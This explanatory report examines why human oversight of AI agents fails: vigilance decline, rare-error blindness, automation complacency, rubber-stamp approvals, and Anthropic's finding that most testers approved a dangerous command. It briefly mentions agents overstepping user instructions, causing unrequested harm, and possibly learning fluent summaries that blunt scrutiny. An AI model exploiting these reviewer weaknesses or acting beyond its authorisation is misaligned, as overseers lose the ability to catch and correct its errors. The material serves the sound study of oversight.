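Some oversight is better than none if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway. But a promise of oversight could leave people worse off if a bad system is approved because of it. Much of Green's evidence concerns algorithms that advise a human decision-maker, so the detection rates may not apply to agents, but the argument about justification does.

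### The person who takes the blame

Naming an overseer also affects who is held responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the overseer to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human may take the blame despite having little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

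Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light in the control room went out, operators thought the valve had closed. But the light only showed whether the valve's control mechanism had power, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. Operators did make mistakes, but the light they were watching showed that the valve had been commanded to close, not whether it had closed.

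An employee who approves an agent's expense claims could end up in a similar position. The log would show a name, a time and an approval, but it might not show that the prompt omitted the currency, or that the employee had another 60 claims to approve that afternoon. Vaccaro and colleagues saw a milder version of this in users of their feeds, who often took responsibility when a control did not do what they expected, even if the control worked at random.

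### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act divides logging and human oversight duties between providers, which develop high-risk systems, and deployers, which use them in their work.

| Article | Who must comply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers | The system can automatically record events over its lifetime, including those relevant to identifying risks and monitoring its operation |
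| 14 | Providers | People can effectively oversee the system: understand its limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of over-reliance, override its output and stop it |
| 26 | Deployers | Overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support; the deployer monitors the system and keeps logs under its control for at least six months |

None of these articles requires a measured detection rate. The word "effectively" in Article 14 comes closest. A regulator could reasonably read it as requiring evidence that overseers catch errors, but a provider could argue that a clear interface, good instructions and a stop button are enough. Article 9 requires testing against metrics set in advance, and Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, but neither explicitly requires anyone to test the overseer. The strictest oversight rule covers remote biometric identification,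 such as recognising faces in a crowd. It generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but even this rule doesn't specify how many false matches they must catch.

The Act goes further than the policies Power's critique would fit best. It names over-reliance as a danger and requires overseers to have authority as well as access to information. A company that left its logs unread would have trouble showing that it had met the duty to monitor.

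These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, the Act's bans on certain practices and its rules for general-purpose models apply, but they don't impose the duties in the table on a company that uses an agent.

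Many agents will remain outside these duties even after 2028. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants generally would be high-risk, while one that only files travel expenses probably would not. The researchers also think the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly, because companies intend agents to work largely without people.

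### What records can do without a reader

A log can be worth having even if it doesn't catch errors as they happen. It preserves evidence for a later investigation, and it can discourage misconduct by people who expect someone to read it.

There is good evidence for deterrence among people. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) reports an experiment with more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Olken measured missing spending by comparing official costs with independent engineers' estimates of what each road should have cost, so the study tested results and not just paperwork. The villages already had financial records when the chance of an audit was 4%, and the experiment raised the likelihood that someone would examine them.

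Deterrence is harder to apply to an agent. An employee who knows their actions are logged may be less likely to switch off a safeguard or approve payments to a friend, but logging doesn't stop an agent from mistaking Canadian dollars for US dollars.

The argument that logs help with later investigation is stronger, provided that the log still exists when someone needs it. The six-month minimum in Article 26 could be too short. If a company deleted its logs after six months and found the currency error in an annual review three months later, it would have the wrong claim but no record of how the agent made it.

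## Why do people miss rare problems in a stream they are watching?

An organisation that discovers nobody reads its agents' logs might assign someone to watch them. That person would see a long run of harmless actions with an occasional error. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War. They have found that people tend to catch fewer rare signals the longer they watch (the vigilance decrement) and miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare (the low-prevalence effect). The low-prevalence effect is probably the bigger concern for someone reading logs.

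### Two hours in front of a clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Though well trained and motivated, they missed more and more of the faint blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council report, describes the "Clock Test" he devised and published in 1948. Participants watched a clock-like hand move in regular steps and had to notice its occasional double steps. There were about 12 double steps per half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. That is roughly one step in 150 if the hand moved once a second.

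Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes of the two-hour watch and then declined more slowly. In many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that oversight policies may not work if they consist mainly of telling someone to pay attention.

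### Seeing less or reporting less

When the detection rate falls, watchers may have become worse at telling signals from harmless events or more reluctant to report what they see. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations.

Suppose each log entry gives the reader some impression of how suspicious it is. Errors look more suspicious than harmless entries on average, but some harmless entries look odd and some errors look fine. The theory treats the two sets of impressions as overlapping bell curves and assumes the reader reports every entry that looks more suspicious than some threshold.

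Researchers can locate the curves and the threshold from two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of real problems that the watcher reports. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless events that the watcher reports as problems. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is sensitivity, the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It is zero for someone who is guessing. The second, c, is the criterion, which measures how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the curves. A watcher with a higher c needs stronger evidence before reporting a problem.

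Consider a watcher whose hit rate falls from 80% to 60% over a shift, while the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 3%.

| | Start of shift | End of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 10% | 3% |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| z(F) | −1.28 | −1.88 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.12 | 2.13 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.22 | 0.81 |

The watcher now misses twice as many problems but can tell problems from harmless events as well as before. Only the threshold has moved.

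This can look like an improvement. If 1,000 log entries contain 10 errors, the watcher catches 8 at the start of the shift and raises 99 false alarms. By the end, the watcher catches 6 and raises about 30 false alarms. The watcher now judges 97% of all entries correctly, up from 90%, and colleagues who investigate the reports have far fewer false alarms to complain about.

The change may even be a sensible response to experience. Klein and Feltmate describe A. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 studies. Craig argued that people begin a watch expecting more signals than there are. As they learn how rare signals are, they report less often, until their reports roughly match the number of signals. The watcher in the example goes from 107 reports to 36, with only 10 errors to find.

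### When sensitivity falls too

Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about whether sensitivity also declines during a watch. Raja Parasuraman offered an influential answer in 1979. In one of his experiments, people listened for three 15-minute blocks to sounds that came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Some heard bursts of noise and had to detect a tone hidden in some of them. Others heard tones and had to detect slightly louder ones, which required comparing each tone with their memory of earlier ones.

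Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of sound rate and memory demand, as a stricter criterion would predict. Sensitivity fell only when the sounds came quickly and listeners also had to rely on memory. Someone who watches an agent live and checks each step against a remembered instruction may be in a similar position, although log entries are very different from tones.

A 1995 analysis by See and colleagues found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions. In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that much of this apparent loss could be an artefact. Many vigilance tasks are so easy that people raise almost no false alarms. If people start to require more evidence before reporting a signal, their hits fall but their false alarms can't fall much further, so calculated sensitivity drops even if they can still detect signals as well as before.

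Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals. Most of the other words were everyday objects, but one group's list also included names of animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. Sensitivity appeared to fall when the researchers counted every word. When they compared the four-legged animals with only the other animals, people's criterion for responding still shifted, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Critics replied that this argument leaves out much of the earlier research, and Klein and Feltmate agree that it doesn't justify dismissing sensitivity loss in every kind of watch.

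People may also stop looking for a while. Suppose the watcher in the example keeps the same sensitivity and threshold but ignores a quarter of the entries. Hits fall from 80% to 60% and false alarms from 10% to 7.5%. The formulas then give a sensitivity of 1.7 instead of 2.1 and a criterion of 0.6 instead of 0.2, as though the watcher had become less perceptive and more cautious. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani used a method that estimates such lapses separately, and found lapses, a stricter criterion and some loss of sensitivity. The next year, other researchers applied the method to a larger dataset and found evidence of lapses rather than lost sensitivity.

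The stricter criterion is therefore the best-supported part of the explanation. Lapses in attention may be just as important for someone overseeing agents, because an ordinary log doesn't show whether a person judged an entry harmless or scrolled past it.

### Overload and boredom

It is less clear why people's performance declines. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) argues that watching consumes limited mental resources, contrary to the common view that it is an easy job that lets people drift off. People rate the workload of vigilance tasks as high, and ultrasound studies show changes in the brain as detection declines. Watching also makes people more distressed and less engaged, especially when the task is difficult.

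The rival explanation is that people miss rare problems because watching is monotonous. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, review evidence that people report more wandering thoughts as a task goes on, and that they often do better when researchers make the task more varied or engaging. A related theory holds that people continually weigh the task against other things they could do, without necessarily being aware of it, and gradually come to favor the alternatives when the task is dull.

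Neither account explains all the evidence. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, point out that depleted resources don't easily explain why the decline starts so early or why a short break reverses it so quickly. Boredom doesn't easily explain declines in complex and engaging tasks. Both may well contribute, in proportions that depend on the job.

The dispute matters in practice because an organisation should give people less to read if agent logs overload them, but more to do if the logs bore them. One study that Hemmerich and colleagues describe found a clear decline at low and high workloads but none at a medium workload, though later studies have not always replicated this result.

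Preventing this decline in performance would not stop people from missing signals. *Vigilance and Target Detection* also describes a series of experiments from the 1960s in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours. Their performance barely declined, but they missed signals throughout.

### When problems are rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published an experiment in which people searched images of luggage for weapons. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in later laboratory studies, the share missed by untrained people reached 40% or more when targets appeared in at most 10% of images.

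A much larger dataset comes from Airport Scanner, a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of these searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had presumably seen the rarest items less often and knew them less well, so expectations may not explain the whole difference. But an overseer is also likely to be unfamiliar with rare errors, having seen few of them.

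Professional training does not remove the effect. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained US airport screeners on five sets of X-rayed bags. Forbidden objects were rare in every set except the fourth, where the screeners were better at finding them. Some of that improvement lasted into the fifth set. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in radiologists and in drivers looking for hazards.

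When targets are rare, people seem to adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a target, much as they do during a long watch. They also seem to stop looking sooner, since a quick glance comes to feel sufficient after hundreds of harmless bags. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that hits and false alarms typically fall together when targets are rare, which fits this explanation.

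Some misses may be hasty responses that people could correct. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that they can correct many of the resulting misses if they get the chance. A pause before an approval takes effect might therefore recover some errors. But when Wolfe's group tried seven ways to improve searches for rare targets, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. It also increased false alarms. For agents, the equivalent would be to seed their work with known faults.

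### Harmless actions by the thousand

The low-prevalence effect matters for oversight because most agent actions are harmless. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. A watcher with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would catch 8 but also report 999 harmless actions, so fewer than 1% of the reports would be correct. With the stricter criterion from the earlier example, the watcher would catch 6 and report about 300 harmless actions, and 98% of the reports would still be wrong. A watcher whose reports are nearly always wrong has good reason to become even stricter.

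Each particular kind of error is rarer than errors overall. Mitroff and Biggs give the example of architectural distortion, a marker of breast cancer that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms, while cancer appears in about 0.5%. Similarly, an agent might make some mistake in one expense claim out of a hundred but confuse two currencies in only one out of several thousand. A reviewer who has learned to spot missing receipts may have no practice spotting currency errors.

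The experiments with web agents and coding agents probably understate this problem, because half or more of the agents' results were wrong. If the low-prevalence effect applies to reading traces, people would miss a larger share of errors in ordinary work, where errors are less common.

A more reliable agent would still be an improvement. If errors became 50 times rarer and people missed four times as large a share of them, the number of missed errors would fall by about 92%. But the reduction would come entirely from the agent, and the overseer would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. An organisation could therefore easily attribute its low number of incidents to human review when the agent's reliability is the cause.

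### How much carries over to agents

Most vigilance experiments differ from log review in ways that ought to help the reviewer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that people in those experiments look for brief signals, while a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A log entry also stays on the screen, and its reader can set the pace, take breaks and understand why the work matters. Peter Hancock, a critic of the research, has argued that the decline in vigilance comes largely from forcing people to keep an artificial watch.

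The best evidence for this view comes from breast cancer screening. *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the work of 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women in England, about 1% of whom had cancer. The experts worked at their own pace, with a median of 36 seconds per woman, and took breaks when they chose.

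The share of cancers the experts detected did not change significantly over as many as 200 women in a row. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. The researchers think the experts began to require stronger signs of cancer before recalling a woman, but that they had been recalling so many women at first that those no longer recalled were mainly women with minimal signs.

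A stricter criterion is not always so harmless. In a Norwegian screening programme, cancer detections fell by about 5% over the first 100 women, while false alarms fell by 19%. That study did not account for cancers the readers missed, so it is weaker evidence. Sharpe and Tyndall also cite research in which trained lifeguards, whatever their experience, became markedly worse within 10 minutes at noticing drowning swimmers. Their job matters at least as much as reading mammograms, but they can miss a swimmer in trouble by looking too late.

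Someone who watches an agent live is more like the lifeguard, because the agent sets the pace and the chance to prevent an action ends when the agent takes it. A person answering a long run of approval prompts is in between, because the agent usually waits for each answer but the prompts keep coming. Reading a log after the run is most like reading mammograms, so the vigilance decrement may be mild or absent there. The low-prevalence effect is more likely to persist, since people showed it even when they could search luggage images for as long as they liked.

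People who review agent logs may do worse than the English mammogram screeners. The screeners were specialists who had to examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. Two of them examined each woman's images, and their screening centres later learned of many of the cancers they had missed. An employee who reviews agent logs between other tasks may have had no training in what an error looks like and may never learn about the ones they missed. Because they set their own pace, they can also speed up much more than the screeners did, or skip entries.

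## Why do people check a reliable system less, and are they wrong to?

People who review an agent's work at their own pace can skip entries, and skipping seems more reasonable the longer the agent goes without a visible mistake. Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for this reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. It differs from losing attention over a long watch, because someone who is alert may also decide not to look. Some researchers treat it as a human failing and others as a sensible use of limited time. It is often sensible, but only if people know roughly how often the system fails, which is hard to know when they rarely check.

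### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers often automate a process because they consider its human operators unreliable. The designers then leave the operators to do whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge thought people would do both jobs badly. Nobody can watch an uneventful display for long, so an alarm has to monitor it instead, but then someone must notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge objected that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

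Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

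If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator can't check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

Bainbridge's argument seems too pessimistic for many AI agents, since checking a result can be much easier than producing it. An agent files expenses faster than any employee could, but an employee can compare the photo of the Toronto receipt with the claim in a few seconds. The argument applies better to a large change in unfamiliar code, where the reviewer may be unable to tell a good solution from one that only looks good.

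### A simulated flight with imperfect automation

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked 40 people to fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either high or low, while for others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

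After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine changed in reliability. Some people in the constant group had a routine that was consistently poor, so the result doesn't just show that people neglect good automation. Perhaps the changes reminded the other group to keep checking.

When participants had nothing to do except monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. But an overseer of agents almost always has other work, because companies use agents largely to free up people's time.

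Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the later research and found complacency in both novices and experts, which simple practice did not overcome. They linked complacency to automation bias, in which people follow an aid's wrong advice or miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and argued that attention is central to both.

### A person in the driver's seat

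On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and did not recognise that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the operator to step in.

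While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, and last looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

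The operator had completed this test route 73 times with the software driving. Even 73 uneventful trips would be statistically compatible with a serious failure on as many as 4% of trips, though that experience may have felt like strong evidence that the car could cope.

Uber could also check on the operator through a camera in the car that faced the driver's seat. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash. The operator had received an award for good performance in late 2017. When managers did examine footage, they identified 18 operators who had broken the company's phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018.

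About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second employee in each car. It had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the vehicle, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations without a response from the driver.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and described the operator's distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

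### The case against "complacency"

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that words like "complacency" often relabel an outcome without explaining it. An investigator sees that an operator missed something, concludes that the operator was complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason for the miss. No evidence could show that this explanation is wrong, because every missed failure seems to confirm it.

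This is a good objection. In Tempe, "complacency" adds little to the facts about the phone, the repetitive route, the absence of a second employee and the unwatched recordings. Those facts also suggest specific remedies, whereas a diagnosis of complacency could just as easily have led to a memo telling operators to be more careful. After the crash, Uber restored the second employee and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

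Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). Someone with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once. If one of them almost never fails, the best strategy is to look at it rarely, and a person who follows that strategy perfectly will still miss some failures. To show that somebody was complacent, researchers therefore have to compare how often the person looked with how often they should have looked, rather than just count the failures they missed.

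*The ironies of human factors*, a 2025 commentary on Bainbridge, argues that specialists tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of their solutions would work without it. An employee who gives less attention to a dependable agent and more to a troublesome one is varying their performance in a way most employers would want.

At least one attempt at the comparison Moray and Inagaki asked for suggests that some complacency is a real mistake. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a simulated flight with one automated task, and found that it did not depend on the automation's reliability. When the model was applied to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation turned out to have used monitoring strategies with higher penalties. The result depends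 on the penalties the model assigns to looking and to missing something.

### When a check is worth its cost

The case for checking less can be written as a simple rule. Check a task when

p · d · L > c

Here p is the chance that the task contains a fault, d is the chance that a check finds the fault, L is the loss that finding it would prevent, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose 2% of an agent's expense claims contain an error, a reviewer finds 40% of the errors in the claims they check, each missed error costs the company $200, and each check costs $1 of the reviewer's time. On average, a check saves 0.02 × 0.40 × $200 = $1.60, so it is worth doing. If the agent's error rate falls to 1%, a check saves only 80 cents and the reviewer should skip it. If an error could lose a whole $20,000 payment, a check would still be worthwhile even if the agent got only one in a thousand such payments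 wrong, because it would save $8 on average.

Under this rule, a reviewer who is bad at finding errors has less reason to look for them. If d fell from 40% to 20%, checking the original claims would no longer be worth $1. The company could then drop the check, but it might do better to make the check more effective or cheaper.

It also matters whether the person who checks is the one harmed by a missed error. The operator in Tempe had to put up with the boredom of watching the road, but the pedestrian suffered the loss. Watching the road was clearly worthwhile when everyone's interests are counted. An employee who reviews claims gives up their own afternoon to save the company's money, so they may reasonably set c higher than their employer would.

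### A fault rate that looks 25 times too low

The biggest difficulty is that reviewers don't know p. They usually estimate it from the faults they have seen, and silent defects make that estimate much too low.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks, and 20 of them contain silent defects. A reviewer who checks 100 tasks at random and catches 40% of the defects in them will find 0.8 defects on average, because the sample will contain about two. Someone who judges by the problems they remember across all 1,000 tasks would put the fault rate at around 0.08%, when the true rate is 2%.

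| Calculation | Apparent fault rate |
|---|---|
| Defects found ÷ all tasks (0.8 ÷ 1,000) | 0.08% |
| Defects found ÷ tasks checked (0.8 ÷ 100) | 0.8% |
| Defects found ÷ tasks checked, corrected for missed defects (0.8 ÷ 100 ÷ 0.40) | 2% |

Given the costs in the expense example, a reviewer who believes the lowest figure will value a check at about 6 cents and stop checking. They will then find no defects, which will seem to confirm that the agent is reliable.

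Dividing by all 1,000 tasks would be reasonable if the agent's faults would be noticed without checking, for example because they crash the program or prompt a customer to complain. The 900 unchecked tasks would then be real evidence of the agent's reliability, but they provide almost none if its faults are silent.

A reviewer can avoid this mistake without knowing p, because the rule depends on p multiplied by d, and the share of checks that find a defect estimates that product directly. In this example the product is 0.8%, so at $200 per defect the reviewer correctly values each check at $1.60. But a good estimate requires many checks, since there is about a 44% chance that 100 checks find nothing.

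The fault rate can also change when a company updates the agent or gives it a new kind of task, so even an accurate estimate can go out of date. For both reasons, checks are useful for deciding how often to check in future, as well as for catching errors. The simple rule leaves out this extra benefit. An organisation that follows Moray and Inagaki's advice should therefore still check some tasks at random, even when each check costs slightly more than it is likely to save.

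### What experienced users do

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

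Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes, with suitable caution, that experienced users "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight".

This explanation is plausible, but the figures would also fit users checking less overall. A user who approves every action can reject a bad one at the prompt. After switching to automatic approval, they must interrupt the agent instead, so interruptions could rise even if the user stops fewer bad actions in total. Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. In 32% of cases, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

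The most experienced users may also be unusual. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day. They may have trusted agents more from the start, or given them harder tasks. Anthropic's default settings probably also explain some of the difference, because they required approval for each action and people take time to change them. Anthropic later changed those defaults on several plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

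People correct agents in ways that a count of interruptions misses. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to the agent. But they pushed back on the agent's response after about 46% of prompts, with similar rates even when they relied on it to write all the code. This suggests that users don't simply accept whatever an agent produces. The pushback rate is less informative about silent defects, because a user has to notice something wrong before pushing back.

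Anthropic also found that people were less involved in harder work. Among tool calls made through its public interface for developers, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks probably contain more errors and can do more damage, so by the checking rule people should check them more. But they also involve many more steps, so checking every step takes more work. Researchers can't tell whether people are making this trade-off well without knowing what share of the errors people catch under each approach, and neither study measured that.

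### Whether using agents erodes the skill to oversee them

The checking rule also treats d, the chance that a check finds a fault, as fixed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that d falls as people use agents, an effect they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate tasks have fewer occasions to gather evidence, question assumptions and diagnose problems, so they gradually lose the skills needed to notice when the agent is wrong.

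They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval, and a tired overseer may approve anything with a fluent explanation. Agents could then learn to produce confident, simplified summaries, which would weaken scrutiny further.

The evidence for the loss of skill is suggestive. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links extended use of AI to weaker critical thinking and fading professional skills, and a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity. They also cite developers who felt "cognitively distant" from code they had to review. But much of this concerns people who use AI to do their work, not people who oversee an agent. Brain activity while writing an essay also can't show whether someone has permanently lost a skill. A direct test would follow overseers for months and measure whether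 they caught a smaller share of known errors over time. Their position paper does not report one.

Losing skill would probably matter, since advanced programmers resolved far more silent defects than beginners in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. But participants also improved after feedback on their earlier solutions. Bainbridge argued that operators develop a working knowledge of a process only through use and feedback. Overseeing an agent might therefore maintain some skills if people learn about the errors they missed, and erode them if they don't.

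Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that authorising an agent's actions in a plan already under way is more demanding than evaluating search results. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. That doubt is reasonable, but it is a prediction about people who have had little time to adapt.

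The effect may be slow to appear. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Many of the developers who review agents' code today also learned to program by writing code themselves. A company that tests its reviewers now may find that they do well, but it can't assume that their successors will too.

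## When does approving an agent's actions become a rubber stamp?

An approval prompt can make an agent wait for a person's answer, but it can't make the person read the request first. Approval becomes a rubber stamp when people give it without the scrutiny it is supposed to certify. If people are doing this, we would expect them to approve dangerous requests almost as readily as harmless ones. In a 2026 study by Anthropic, 86% of people approved a clearly dangerous command.

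### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

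Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic compared them with the classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode", an AI model that reads proposed actions and allows or blocks them. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported that testers had approved 800 of those, and had refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

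| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier would have caught alone.

If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, their detection rate implies that they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they caught 6. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, so the testers helped least with the commands for which a second check would have been most useful.

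Detection also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the older finding that people report fewer problems when they expect few. But testers who completed 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for instance by working faster, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

With detection rates this low, approval barely lowers the chance that a request is dangerous. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous. If a person catches 13.6% of dangerous requests, about one in 116 of the requests they approve is still dangerous. With a 5% detection rate, it is about one in 105.

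### Reasons to doubt the numbers

Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default on several plans, and the same article promotes the feature's productivity benefits. That's a good reason to want someone else to repeat the experiment, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and people may care less about what an agent does to a test environment than to their company's database. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, found that 82% of survey respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The detection rate at work could therefore be well above 13.6%. However, people who know that a study is evaluating them may be more careful than usual.

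It is also unclear whether the testers read the command and misjudged it or never read it. Clearer wording could help in the first case but would do little in the second.

The classifier's 89% catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic did not report a false-alarm rate for this study. The best available figure comes from its earlier article on building auto mode, in which the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from employees' real sessions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped its instructions. These figures are for an earlier version of the classifier, but they suggest that it doesn't block indiscriminately.

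In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. The earlier article called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The new study suggests that such people are uncommon, but it didn't measure how well they review actions. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

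Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or given the agent different work.

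The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the rate of harm across all sessions. If the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have caused slightly more serious harm per session overall, despite its lower percentage among flagged sessions.

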